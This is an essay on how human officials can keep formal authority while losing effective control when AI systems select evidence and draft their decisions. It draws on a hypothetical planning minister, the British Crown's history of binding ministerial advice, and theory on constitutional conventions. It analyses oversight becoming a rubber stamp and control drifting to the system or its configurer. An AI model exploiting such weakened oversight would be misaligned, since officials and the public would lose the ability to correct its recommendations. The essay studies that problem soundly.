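# Formal Human Authority and Effective Control When AI Systems Advise on Most Decisions

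## The difference between deciding and approving

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, whoever in fact shapes it. Effective control is the power to determine the outcome by one's own judgement. The same person often holds both, but they can be separated. For example, constitutional monarchs sign laws they did not choose, and company boards pass plans their managers wrote. AI advisory systems create a new form of this separation when they select evidence, recommend a course or draft a decision while a human keeps the right to decide. If officials rely on such systems for most of what they sign, they may keep formal authority after they have lost effective control. The idea of gradual disempowerment reflects the same worry on a larger scale, that humans could suffer a lasting loss of influence over institutions as AI replaces their work and judgement in many small steps.

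In a hypothetical case, a minister has forty planning appeals on her desk and four hours to deal with them, or six minutes each. For each appeal, an AI advisory system has read the submissions, picked out the evidence, recommended a result and drafted the decision letter. She signs all forty letters without changing any.

The record of that afternoon fits at least two histories. In one, the minister wrote the policy that the system applies, read the original objections in the five files that worried her, and last month sent back three drafts, which her officials rewrote. She signs because she agrees. In the other, a contractor chose the criteria, she has read only summaries, and the department has let go the planners who could have written a different letter. The signatures are the same in both, and a few crossings-out would not show which history is true, since a minister can soften the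 wording of ten letters without changing any result, and can also overturn a sound recommendation on a whim. The two histories differ in what would have happened if the minister had disagreed, which a signature does not record.

The second history also does not show that the machine governed. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper on AI agents in organisations, argues that an agent with no ambition of its own is an instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. On that view, the contractor holds the control that the minister has lost. The argument assumes that the system behaves as its configuration intends, which may be too optimistic. But whether the minister still decides is a separate question from who decides in her place, and it can be clear that she no longer decides even when it is unclear who does.

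### Three conditions of effective control

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the distinction its standard modern form in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They contrast "the right to decide" with "the effective control over decisions", which they call real authority. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A country's president likewise controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

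A person has effective control of a decision when the outcome depends on their judgement, they can form that judgement independently of the adviser, and their refusal would take effect. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose that one of the forty files concerns houses on a flood plain. The minister has read the engineers' reports herself and thinks the recommended approval is a mistake. If she refused, her officials would hold back the approval letter and write another. But the head of government's office keeps a tally of ministers who depart from recommendations, and the minister decided in the spring to sign whatever arrives. Although she has formed her own view and her refusal would take effect, the outcome does not depend on what she thinks, because she would sign either way.

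In a second version of the case, the minister is conscientious and under no pressure. She rejects any draft whose reasoning fails to persuade her, and a rejected draft goes no further. But all she knows about the flood plain comes from the system's four-paragraph summary, which leaves out the engineers' warning, and nobody else in the department has opened the file. The outcome depends on her judgement, but she has nothing except the summary on which to base it. She would not need a second source for all forty decisions in an afternoon. It might be enough to read the originals in a few files of her own choosing, or to ask a planner who has not worked from the summary.

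A person's judgement can affect a decision even when her refusal would not stop it. Suppose a system offers a minister two drafts, approval with a drainage requirement and approval without one. She studies the original evidence and picks the draft with the requirement, and the department issues it. Her judgement decided between the drafts, but if she had rejected both, a statutory deadline would have passed and approval would have followed automatically. Whether she can stop the approval by refusing depends on the fallback, meaning what happens, or who does the work, if she refuses the recommendation. *The Authority Resolution Framework* takes a related point from the sociologist Max Weber, who separated the formal right to issue a command from the probability that anyone will obey it.

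The closest published parallel to these conditions is in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which examines when a person supervising a high-risk AI system can really reduce its risks. The supervisor needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when), self-control, and fitting intentions. The paper calls choices that change nothing "pseudo-options". Its examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that by default ignores what the supervisor does. Self-control covers attention as well as freedom from pressure, so if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the supervisor may hold every necessary power and still fail to use it. Reviewing forty files at six minutes each could well be that dull.

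The list from Sterz and colleagues differs from the conditions above in two ways. First, their condition of epistemic access requires sufficient knowledge, whoever supplies it, so a thoroughly briefed minister could meet it even if her adviser wrote every word of the briefing. Independence requires more, because she cannot judge from the briefing alone whether it is sufficient. Second, their list includes fitting intentions, which do not belong in a test of control. They need this condition because they define good oversight by its success in reducing risk. A minister who reads everything and then refuses an appeal to spite a rival governs badly, but she is still in control.

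*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a paper on research teams, says that the person approving a recommendation must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. Without these abilities, according to the paper, the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the human may be blamed for results beyond their control.

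Control also comes in degrees and exists at different levels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The planning minister may have no effective control over any single appeal and still control planning policy, provided that she sets the rules, reliably learns how the forty letters affected the housing supply, and can change the rules if she dislikes the result. We can therefore say whether she "still governs" only after specifying which decision we mean.

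### Where advice enters a decision

Organisations routinely have some people approve what others have prepared, and *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) explains why. The paper examines how organisations survive when the people who make the important decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. It divides a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly). Initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same people, are together called decision management, and ratification and monitoring are called decision control. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits all protect the people who bear the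 risk by separating decision management from decision control.

Subordinates initiate projects because they have what the paper calls specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. A board that devised every project itself would not use that knowledge. Ratification in this scheme is a real choice, and the person who ratifies loses nothing merely by not having had the idea.

In the planning case, the system's recommendation and draft are initiation, the minister's signature is ratification, issuing the letter is implementation, and any later review of how the decisions turned out is monitoring. AI advice enters at initiation, where Fama and Jensen would expect specialised knowledge, and it can still have considerable influence there. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in firms, uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction to argue that a system that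 proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

The difficulty is greater when the same system also works at the other steps. It may write the summary that the minister reads when she ratifies a proposal, and compile the quarterly report from which she learns how last quarter's decisions went. Fama and Jensen use "separation" to mean that no individual has exclusive rights of both management and control over the same decisions. On the organisation chart, the minister alone still has control, but in substance one adviser has prepared the proposal, the grounds for judging it and the evidence on whether it worked.

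Fama and Jensen's account of boards of directors shows what a ratifier needs to be an effective check. Their board can hire, dismiss and pay the top managers. It hears from each top manager about the others' proposals, and from lower-level managers about the top ones, and it shields the managers on the board from reprisals so that the information keeps coming. Even then, they write, the board is not an effective device for control unless it limits the discretion of individual top managers. A minister with one source of advice cannot cross-check it in this way. The theory also needs to be applied to government with caution, because Fama and Jensen analyse private organisations, in which a falling share price, a hostile takeover or competition punishes a board that approves proposals without scrutiny. A ministry has no share price, so the fact that an approval procedure has survived there for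 years is weak evidence that it works.

### The Crown and the two parts of a constitution

Constitutional writers had studied offices of this kind for more than a century before the economists did, and their main example was the British monarchy. The Crown is the legal name for the executive authority of the British state, with the monarch at its head. Ministers are the politicians who run the government, led by the prime minister. They answer to Parliament, which consists of the monarch, the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. Many of the government's powers come from statutes, the Acts that Parliament passes. A prerogative is a power that legally belongs to the Crown and comes from custom, not statute.

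Torrance (2023), in *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*, a briefing for members of Parliament, sorts prerogative powers by who uses them. The King alone chooses the prime minister, though strong convention guides the choice. He appoints other ministers and grants pardons on ministers' advice. Ministers themselves handle much of the business of treaties and decide which foreign states to recognise. Where a prerogative and a statute conflict, the statute prevails. Torrance also cites the legal historian F. W. Maitland, who told his students that the word "crown" was "a convenient cover for ignorance" and that they should always ask who legally has the power. The answer to that question identifies who holds formal authority, but not who is in control.

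Formally, no bill becomes law without royal assent, and an election cannot begin until the monarch dissolves Parliament. The Institute for Government's *The monarch, royal family and parliament* explains that in practice assent is a formality that no monarch has withheld since 1708, and that the monarch dissolves Parliament only at the government's request. A constitutional convention, an unwritten rule that officials treat as binding although courts do not normally enforce it, requires the monarch to accept ministers' advice. Most routine advice reaches the palace as a short written submission, and Torrance notes that many submissions do not try to explain why the monarch should do what they recommend. The monarch often accepts by writing "approved" and initials at the top, and responsibility then passes to the minister who gave the advice.

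The journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic description of this arrangement in 1867. His essay *The Cabinet* divides constitutions into dignified parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and efficient parts, by which they work and rule. The Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister headed the efficient part. Bagehot defined the Cabinet, the real executive, as a committee of the legislature chosen to rule the nation. He compared an old constitution to an old man who still dresses in the fashion of his youth, because the visible part stays the same while the part out of sight has wholly changed.

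Bagehot argued that a constitution must first gain authority and then use it, and that the dignified parts win the loyalty that the efficient parts use. The planning minister's signature could serve a similar purpose. It makes forty letters lawful and gives the disappointed applicants somebody to blame, and it would do both even if she had decided nothing. The value of a human sign-off is therefore not evidence that the human is in control. Bagehot also admitted that the line between the parts was not exact. An office can be dignified in nearly all its work and still be efficient in a small part of it. The Crown, for example, kept some real choice of ministers, and Lord Melbourne had come to lead the Whigs ahead of other contenders because William IV preferred him.

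Bagehot gave a similar account of the voters in his introduction to the second edition of *The English Constitution*. The mass of them, he thought, "did not really form their own opinions". They could choose between two parties with ready-made programmes, and were "competent to decide an issue selected by the higher classes" but no more. These electors met two of the three conditions, since the result depended on their votes and a party they rejected lost. In his account, they lacked the third, independent judgement. The portrait is contemptuous and rests on Bagehot's impressions of shopkeepers and clerks, but he did not offer it as a complaint, because he believed that this deference made cabinet government possible.

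### Ordinary reliance and the loss of control

Relying on others is not in itself a sign of failure. Bagehot wrote in *The Cabinet* that people in general could not get through a day's work if they had to reason out every step afresh. Aghion and Tirole argue formally that a superior who knows little about a project does best to rubber-stamp her subordinate's proposal, since she might otherwise pick something worse, so long as their interests do not diverge too far. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override accurate or fair system outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. No government would pass a test that required the minister to rework all forty files, and such a test might well lead to worse decisions.

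In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can always reverse her subordinate, by assumption, and can always learn more about a project if she is willing to make the effort. She can therefore stop relying on him whenever she chooses, but the minister may not be able to stop relying on her drafts. Niu (2026) observes in *The Chancellor Trap* that approving a polished draft is easier than rebuilding the record behind it. A department that takes the easier course every day will see less and less reason to pay for planners, keep the original submissions in usable order, or ask for a second draft. Relying on the drafts can be sensible each day and still, over time, leave the department unable to work without them. The minister should therefore be asked how many of the forty decisions she could have had someone else prepare from the original papers, and how long that would have taken.

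## How the advice of British ministers came to bind the Crown

The British Crown came to depend on its ministers gradually, much as a department comes to depend on its drafts. Nobody decided that it should, and the change took about two centuries. Stuart kings chose their own advisers and ignored their advice when they wished. By the early twentieth century, according to Torrance, it was firmly established that the monarch used virtually all prerogative powers on binding advice, meaning a minister's recommendation that the monarch must by convention follow. Blackburn (2022), in *The Constitutional Role and Working of the Monarchy in the United Kingdom*, calls "advice" a polite term for direction and instruction.

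The law changed much less than the practice. The Bill of Rights of 1689 stopped the monarch from suspending laws or levying taxes without Parliament's consent, but the monarch kept the legal power to appoint and dismiss ministers, to dissolve Parliament and to refuse bills. Over the following 150 years, monarchs lost the means to use those powers against their ministers' wishes.

### Money and the last refusal of a bill

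After James II fled the country in 1688, Parliament offered the throne to William III and Mary II. William was at war with France for most of his reign and could not pay for the war from his own revenues, so he had to keep summoning Parliament to ask for taxes. According to *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, the new balance between Parliament and Crown made the government's promises more credible, which allowed it to reorganise its finances.

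Economic historians disagree about which reforms mattered. Douglass North and Barry Weingast stressed those that held kings to their financial commitments. Cox (2011), in *War, Moral Hazard, and Ministerial Responsibility*, argues that kings broke these commitments because of moral hazard, the temptation to run risks when others will bear the losses. He sees the main remedy as making royal advisers answer for all the consequences of the Crown's policies. Other critics argue that the important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply afterwards. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that the earlier precedents did not make the reforms less revolutionary. If he is right, advisers' responsibility was part of the settlement from the start.

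Monarchs continued for a time to veto bills after they came to depend on parliament for taxes. William refused five public bills between 1692 and 1696, but in 1694 he accepted a similar version of one of them, which required frequent parliaments. The consequences of refusing were clearer in Scotland, which still had its own parliament. Queen Anne withheld assent from the Scottish Act of Security in 1703, the Scottish parliament then withheld taxes, and she assented in 1704.

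The last refusal of royal assent came in 1708, when Queen Anne refused a bill for settling the militia in Scotland. The usual account is that her ministers advised the refusal because they feared that the militia would be disloyal. It can look as if she overruled her government, because the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* states only that she refused the bill, and Blackburn writes that she "objected" to it.

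The timing supports that account. British History Online's *First Parliament of Great Britain*, a parliamentary history printed in 1742, gives the sequence of events. During the winter the Commons resolved that Scotland's militia should follow the English model. On 4 March a secretary of state warned them that the French were preparing an invasion at Dunkirk on behalf of the Pretender, the Catholic claimant to the throne. On 11 March Anne came to the House of Lords, assented to eight public bills, and announced news she had received that morning: the French fleet had sailed north with the Pretender on board. A bill to arm a Scottish militia had become dangerous. The history does not mention the militia bill or any advice about it, so the evidence for the ministers' role comes from later accounts and the circumstances. But the address that the Commons presented on 12 March thanked the Queen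 for her news and did not complain about a lost bill, which would be odd if she had just defied her government.

When Queen Anne issued the last royal veto in 1708, she was probably doing what her ministers wanted. The Crown may therefore have lost the ability to veto a bill on its own judgement somewhat earlier, or a good deal later. By 1910 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, could tell the Commons that the veto was "literally as dead as Queen Anne".

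### A Cabinet without the King

Queen Anne regularly sat with her Cabinet, but George I, who succeeded her in 1714, stopped attending, and a prime minister came to preside in his place. Torrance dates the King's withdrawal to 1714 and attributes it largely to his poor English, though other accounts place it around 1717 and point out that he could speak French with his ministers.

George I still read papers and saw ministers one at a time, but he no longer heard them argue with each other. A king who is present at the discussion learns which minister has doubts and which options were rejected, and he can take a side. If he receives the conclusion afterwards, he has to ask about the discussion, which requires knowing what to ask.

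The loss grew when the Cabinet began to give the monarch a single, united recommendation, "without indication of any internal dissent", in the words of a historian whom Torrance quotes. The monarch could no longer back the ministers who agreed with him, because he was not supposed to know who they were. The palace still received information about the Cabinet's decisions. Between 1916 and 1939, for instance, it got the conclusions of Cabinet meetings with a covering note from the prime minister, but these did not give the monarch a second opinion.

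### Patronage, parties and the dismissal of 1834

A king who disliked his ministers' advice could still try to replace them. But the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, whom Torrance cites, said that in practice the King had to take the advice unless he could find other ministers able to keep a majority in the House of Commons.

For most of the eighteenth century, a king who rejected his ministers' advice could find others to replace them. The Crown could win support in Parliament by giving offices, pensions and contracts to members and their relatives. Many constituencies had only a handful of voters, and governments with royal backing almost never lost a general election. In December 1783 George III dismissed the coalition led by Charles James Fox and Lord North and appointed William Pitt, who was 24. Pitt lacked a majority for three months, then won the election of 1784. In 1807 the King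 demanded that his ministers promise never again to propose relief for Catholics. They refused, he replaced them, and the new ministry also won an election.

By then the supply of patronage was shrinking. In 1694 William III had vetoed a bill to restrict it by making members of Parliament stand for re-election if they accepted a Crown office. In 1782 Parliament abolished several court offices, barred government contractors from the Commons and took the vote away from revenue officers. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the smallest constituencies and widened the electorate. Over the same decades, members who had once supported whichever ministry the King appointed became more firmly attached to parties and followed their leaders into opposition. As a result, the Crown had fewer possible advisers.

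In May 1832, William IV's ministers asked him to create enough new peers to carry the reform bill through the House of Lords, and resigned when he refused. The Duke of Wellington tried to form a government and failed, and within about a week the King had to take the old ministers back.

Two years later he tried again. In November 1834 Lord Althorp, who led the government in the Commons, inherited a peerage and had to move to the Lords. The King disliked the proposed replacement, Lord John Russell, and dismissed Lord Melbourne's ministry although it still had a majority. He appointed Sir Robert Peel, who called an election. Peel's Conservatives gained about a hundred seats but were still a minority. After repeated defeats in the Commons, Peel resigned in April 1835, and the King had to reappoint Melbourne.

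George III dismissed a ministry in 1783 and won the election that followed. His son William IV did the same in 1834 and lost. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on very few cases, and more than patronage had changed between them. For example, the Fox–North coalition had been unpopular, and Pitt turned out to be a gifted leader. Jennings considered 1783, not 1834, the last true dismissal, perhaps because Melbourne had himself told the King that the ministry's future was in doubt. Later politicians still drew a firm lesson from 1834. During the crisis over Irish Home Rule, Asquith reminded George V that the episode had damaged the Crown's authority and that Queen Victoria had taken care never to repeat it. The King had the same legal power to dismiss a government in 1835 as in 1783, but he could no longer expect to get his way by using it.

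### Why whoever answers for an act must control it

These losses explain why monarchs gave in, but not why people came to think monarchs ought to. The British constitution had a separate argument for that, the doctrine of ministerial responsibility. Ministers answer to Parliament for what the Crown does, so they must decide what it does.

The doctrine began as a way for Parliament to punish the king's advisers, since it could not try the king himself without a revolution. In 1678 the Commons impeached the Earl of Danby, Charles II's chief minister, over letters that asked France for money. The King had added a note saying that Danby wrote by his order, but Danby still spent several years in the Tower of London. A minister who can be punished for a decision has good reason to insist on making it himself. This arrangement also benefits the monarch, who escapes blame, and Parliament, since punishing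 a minister who could only obey would deter nobody.

Making advisers responsible without giving them control worked badly. The Act of Settlement of 1701 required members of the Privy Council, the monarch's formal body of advisers, to sign the resolutions they had advised. Torrance notes that Parliament repealed the rule within a few years because many members had stopped giving advice.

By 1807 the argument had nearly reached its modern form. Lord Erskine, who had just lost office when George III removed the ministry, told the House of Lords that the King "cannot act but by advice", and that whoever holds office sanctions what is done, wherever the idea came from. Peel accepted what this implied in 1835, when he took responsibility for William IV's dismissal of Melbourne. Although Peel had been in Italy at the time, he considered himself responsible because he had agreed to replace Melbourne.

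Torrance reports that the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey distinguishes two kinds of advice by who is responsible when the head of state acts on it. Formal advice from responsible ministers binds the head of state, and the ministers take on the responsibility. The monarch has no obligation to follow informal advice from a former minister, a judge or a private secretary, and remains responsible for acting on it. In 1957, for example, Elizabeth II sought informal advice from Winston Churchill and other senior figures about who should be the next prime minister.

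The doctrine also came to cover more of the monarch's conduct. A Cabinet Office handbook of 1954 held ministers responsible for the monarch's omissions as well as acts, and noted a tendency to treat "more and more matters" as politically significant. The doctrine could reach even the monarch's Christmas broadcast. In 1968 a reference to the country's "serious economic difficulties" was dropped from the text after the government saw a draft, and in 1973 Edward Heath advised the Queen to leave out a passage on the economy. Margaret Thatcher nevertheless told the Commons in 1984 that the Queen did not make these broadcasts on the advice of British ministers.

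The political scientist Vernon Bogdanor, whom Torrance also quotes, argues that the rule first protected Parliament and the people from arbitrary royal power, and now protects the monarch from political controversy. It may similarly protect an official who signs whatever is recommended, provided that someone else actually takes the blame.

### What the right to be consulted is worth

Bagehot thought the monarch still had three rights: to be consulted by ministers, to encourage them and to warn them. He added that a wise king would want no others. Judged by the three conditions of effective control, these rights protect a monarch's ability to form a judgement and to voice it. They do not make a refusal take effect, so the monarch can use them to influence ministers only by persuasion.

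Monarchs have sometimes persuaded ministers to change their plans. In 1917 the British Cabinet offered asylum to the deposed Tsar of Russia, who was George V's cousin. The King's private secretary told the prime minister, David Lloyd George, how strongly the King objected, and the government withdrew the invitation. In 1945, Torrance writes, George VI persuaded Clement Attlee to make Ernest Bevin foreign secretary rather than Hugh Dalton, though Attlee later denied that the King's view had been decisive. In 1951 George VI objected when Churchill wanted to call Anthony Eden "Deputy Prime Minister", and Churchill dropped the title.

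Royal resistance has also failed. George V wanted to keep Sir William Robertson as head of the army in 1918, but backed down when Lloyd George threatened to resign. In 1929 he resisted receiving a Soviet ambassador until the foreign secretary made clear that the whole Cabinet advised it. Both times, the ministers cared enough to force the issue. Lord Esher, an adviser to George V, had already stated the rule that a king may refuse advice he thinks wrong and is justified if the minister yields, but must give way if the minister persists with a majority behind him. Under that rule, the monarch can win only the disputes that ministers do not think worth pursuing.

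Twomey doubts that many governments would give up office over a quarrel with the head of state, so a monarch may be able to refuse advice more often than one would expect. A monarch can also discourage questionable advice by asking the minister to put it in writing for possible publication. When Harold Wilson proposed in 1965 to send Lord Mountbatten to Rhodesia to present an honour to its governor, the Queen's private secretary replied that she would want definite advice in writing, preferably in a form fit for publication, and that she might still say no.

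The evidence on the monarch's routine influence is much thinner. The prime minister sees the monarch every week, nobody takes minutes, and the law exempts their communications from freedom of information requests. Most of what the public knows comes from retired prime ministers. John Major found the Queen's knowledge of Commonwealth countries invaluable, and Tony Blair, at her golden wedding banquet, called her advice worth having. Blackburn suspects that such remarks may be "polite exaggerations". In a 1992 documentary, the Queen herself claimed only that she could occasionally put a point of view that ministers had perhaps not considered.

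Under one written procedure, Parliament asks for the monarch's consent before passing a bill that affects the prerogative or the Crown's property and private interests. Scott (2024), in *The Crown, Consent, and Devolution*, reports that the first known case for a public bill dates from 1728, twenty years after the last refusal of assent. One explanation is that Parliament wanted to avoid spending time on a bill that the monarch would then veto. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2014 that the procedure gives the monarch no undue influence, because the monarch consents or refuses on ministers' advice. Scott doubts this because the records show several rounds of consultation between the government, the palaces and the royal lawyers. He thinks the Crown's part may be substantive and "possibly decisive".

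If he is right, the monarch still has some influence at a stage that leaves no refusal on record. Political scientists call it anticipated reaction when an adviser adjusts a proposal in advance to what the decision-maker would accept. Twomey makes a related argument about reserve powers, which a head of state may use without or against ministers' advice in exceptional cases. She argues that the mere existence of these powers once deterred governments from improper conduct. A monarch who approves every proposal may therefore still have some influence, though the monarch's successes were mostly on matters close to the palace, such as relatives, property and titles.

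### Which causes carry over to AI advisers

A 2009 British government review, quoted by Torrance, explains the transfer of power by saying that government became more complex and monarchs passed work to their advisers. That accounts for delegation, but it cannot be the whole reason that advice became binding. George III read his papers diligently for decades while the business of government grew, and he still changed his ministers when he objected to them. His son was defeated in 1835 because he lacked alternative ministers with a majority in the Commons. Several causes changed at the same time, and one country's history cannot show exactly how much each contributed. But the order of events suggests that overload and lack of expertise led monarchs to take advice most of the time, and that this habit became a necessity because the consequences of refusing grew more serious.

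The planning minister faces the first two pressures acutely, since she has little time for each file and may know nothing about the site. Whether she also faces the third depends on whether her department still has planners who could prepare another draft, just as William IV needed a second set of ministers. If the department has let them go, she will have no replacement for a rejected draft when the deadline passes, so refusing can have serious consequences even if the AI system threatens nothing.

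Of the other advantages British ministers had over an AI system, the most important was the backing of an elected House of Commons. After 1832, a king who overrode his ministers also overrode the voters who had chosen the majority, and this gave the ministers' advice a moral claim to obedience. Nobody elects an AI system, so a minister who rejects its recommendation may be unwise but does not wrong anyone merely by rejecting it. The British case therefore gives no reason to expect that following AI advice will become a duty of the same kind, though habit or office rules might still produce something similar.

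The same difference should make the change easier to reverse. A monarch could have regained real power only by taking it from Parliament, whereas a minister would be taking her decisions back from a contractor or a piece of software, and few voters would object. Her obstacle would be the practical work of rebuilding the staff and the records.

Ministers could also resign, and George V gave way in 1918 because Lloyd George threatened to do so. An AI system that only selects evidence and writes drafts cannot make that threat. But its supplier can end the contract or change the product, and a department with no other source of drafts would then face some of the same difficulties as a king without a government.

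AI advice differs most from the British pattern in who takes the blame. When ministers took control of the Crown's decisions, they also took the blame for them. AI advice is more like Twomey's informal advice, which creates no obligation and leaves the person who receives it responsible. So control may pass to the system, or to whoever configures it, while the minister still answers to Parliament for the result. Answering for mistakes could make her more careful, or it could make her more deferential if she expects more criticism for a bad decision that went against the recommendation than for one that followed it. The history of the Crown doesn't show which is more likely, because the monarch did not have to answer for the decisions that ministers took over.

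The British history suggests that if the law held suppliers responsible for the decisions their systems recommend, they would have the same motive as ministers to demand control. They might seek it through contract terms that discourage officials from departing from the output. Or they might stop giving firm recommendations, as privy counsellors did after 1701.

Some expectations about AI advisers don't depend on the special advantages that ministers had. Legal powers can stay intact while control disappears, because closing an office or no longer circulating the original papers doesn't require amending a law. A single recommendation that hides disagreement will weaken the person who receives it, whether it comes from a united Cabinet or from one AI system that weighs the evidence and reports only its conclusion. People who rarely refuse advice also may not know what would happen if they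 did. William IV's father had twice changed his government and won the election that followed, but William learned that this precedent no longer held only when he lost. A minister who relies on AI advice can find out with less risk by rejecting a few drafts in ordinary cases and seeing whether anyone can write new ones.

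## How a repeated practice becomes a rule that officials feel bound by

British monarchs follow ministers' advice because they believe they must, whereas the planning minister may sign her forty letters only because the drafts are usually good. If she and her successors keep signing for years, the department could come to treat it as a duty, or it could remain a habit. Constitutional lawyers have long had to distinguish duties from habits, because governments regularly do many things that no rule requires.

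The American president pardons a turkey every Thanksgiving. *Conventions in Court* (Vermeule, 2013) uses the ceremony to illustrate regular behaviour without obligation, since no sensible person would be outraged if a president dropped it. The members of the Electoral College, who formally elect the president, behave just as predictably. The framers of the constitution expected them to vote independently, but by the middle of the nineteenth century they had a firm duty to vote for their own party's candidate. An elector who votes for somebody else can expect to be accused of betrayal.

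Vermeule, an American law professor, holds that a regular practice becomes a convention when people follow it out of a sense of obligation. The obligation is thin when people fear retaliation, public criticism or defeat at the next election, and thick when they believe political morality requires them to comply. Some officials absorb a rule so completely that breaking it never occurs to them. An observer can hardly tell these cases apart, because a person who obeys out of fear loses nothing by claiming to act on principle.

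### Dicey's division and Jennings's test

The classic account of constitutional conventions comes from the Oxford lawyer A. V. Dicey, who in 1885 divided the rules of the constitution into laws, which courts enforce, and conventions, which they do not. On this view a government can act unconstitutionally without breaking the law. Dicey sometimes argued that officials obey conventions because anyone who breaks one will eventually have to break the law too. For example, a government that did not summon Parliament for over a year would lose its legal authority to collect some taxes and to discipline the army. Vermeule replies that Dicey gave no convincing general reason to expect this. A minister who refuses to answer for a department's failures, for instance, breaks a convention but may never have to break a law.

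Dicey sorted rules by who enforces them, which does not help to decide whether a practice is a rule at all. In *The Law and the Constitution*, Ivor Jennings proposed three questions to decide this: what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He thought a single precedent might be enough if there was a good reason for the rule, while a long series without a reason would establish nothing unless it was certain that the people concerned had regarded themselves as bound.

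### The Patriation Reference

Canada's Supreme Court used these questions in 1981. At the time, only the British Parliament could amend important parts of the Canadian constitution. The federal government wanted to ask it to pass one last Act, which would bring the constitution under Canadian control and add an amending formula and a bill of rights. Eight of the ten provinces objected. Three asked their courts of appeal whether the federal government needed the provinces' agreement, and the courts disagreed. Manitoba's court held that neither law nor convention required it, while Newfoundland's held that both did.

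The Supreme Court of Canada decided the appeals together in *Constitutional Amendment References 1981 (Manitoba, Newfoundland and Quebec)* (1981), usually called the Patriation Reference. It held by seven to two that the law did not require the provinces' agreement, but by six to three that a convention did. Four judges joined both majorities, so in their view the government had a legal right to do something it was constitutionally bound not to do. The Court also rejected the idea that a convention can become law over time.

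*Canada's Unwritten Constitutional Order* (Rowe and Déplanche, 2020) explains how the majority applied Jennings's test. The majority identified the five amendments since 1867 that had affected provincial powers, such as the 1930 Act that gave the western provinces control of their natural resources. The federal government had obtained provincial consent for all five. The majority also gave weight to a negative precedent, in which the government did not proceed with a proposed amendment that Ontario and Quebec had opposed. The reason for the rule was federalism, since the provinces would have little independence if the central government alone could rewrite their powers.

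Showing that officials believed a rule bound them proved harder. In 1982 Quebec, by then the only province still opposed, argued that convention gave it a veto of its own. The Court disagreed, partly because it found no evidence that the federal government or the other provinces had ever thought a Quebec veto bound them. It held that political actors must have recognised a convention explicitly, in speech or writing. The political scientist Andrew Heard objected that such a statement is "a rare gem indeed", because people in high office often do not comment when they act. His objection is strong because officials seldom state what they take for granted, so the Court's requirement could make the most deeply accepted rules the hardest to prove.

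Although the Court could not enforce the convention, its ruling affected the negotiations. Lederman, a Canadian constitutional lawyer, wrote that the decision moved the country much closer to a solution by settling questions about the right way to make such changes. In November 1981 the federal government and every province except Quebec reached an agreement. Vermeule's general explanation for such effects is that when a court publicly recognises a convention, everyone learns what counts as a breach, and the court can leave the punishment to politics. He quotes the British scholar Geoffrey Marshall, who observed that politicians may accept that conventions bind them and still disagree about whether a particular one exists.

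### Belief, good reasons and declarations

Officials can feel bound by a rule that has no good reason behind it, or fail to notice a rule that has one. Writers on conventions disagree about whether a convention depends on officials feeling bound or on there being a good reason for the rule. Albert (2016), in *Como normas constitucionais não escritas mudam Constituições escritas*, reads Jennings's test as depending on what political actors think, feel and eventually do. On this reading, whether a convention exists is a question of fact about those actors, which leaves little room for saying that they are all mistaken.

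In 1959, Marshall and Graeme Moodie defined conventions as rules "considered to be binding by and upon those who operate the Constitution". In his 1984 book on the subject, Marshall suggested an alternative, that conventions are the rules officials *ought* to feel bound by if they have considered the precedents and reasons correctly. Under this definition, a critic could argue that a whole government had misunderstood its own conventions. Joseph Jaconelli has asked why one generation's practice should bind the next. He found the most plausible answer in reciprocity, where a party in power accepts limits because it expects its opponents to accept them when they are in power.

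Vermeule thinks Jennings's third question is a mistake. He argues that people need rules to coordinate because they disagree about reasons, so a convention cannot depend on their first agreeing that there is a good reason for it. That seems right about whether a convention exists. But the reasons officials give are still useful evidence, because they show what people think the rule is for and when they would stop following it.

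Scholars also disagree about whether conventions have to grow out of practice. In *Top-Down Constitutional Conventions* (2018), Adam Perry and Adam Tucker argue that people in authority can create some conventions deliberately by laying down a rule. On this view, a prime minister's instructions on ministerial conduct could bind from the day they are issued, before there are any precedents. This works only if ministers accept the prime minister's authority to make such rules, so belief still matters, but it is a belief about the person who makes the rule. Practice can also change quickly without any declaration. Thomas Jefferson established that presidents had a duty to send Congress their State of the Union message in writing rather than deliver it in person. More than a century later Woodrow Wilson delivered his in person, and presidents now have a duty to do so.

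### Rules that last because breaking them is costly

Vermeule describes conventions as equilibria, arrangements that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. One version of the idea comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two parties in a legislature could each exploit a gap in its rules. If both hold back, each gains 3 points per session. If only one exploits the gap, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both exploit it, each gains 1.

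In a single session, exploiting the gap earns a party more points whatever the other party does. If the sessions continue indefinitely and one breach ends all restraint, a party that breaks the convention gains 2 extra points now and loses 2 in every later session. If it values a point in the next session at δ points today, where δ is between 0 and 1, the later losses are worth 2δ/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good as breaking the convention when these losses are at least 2, which requires δ to be at least one half. A party that expects to lose its seats permanently at the next election has a much lower δ and less reason to hold back.

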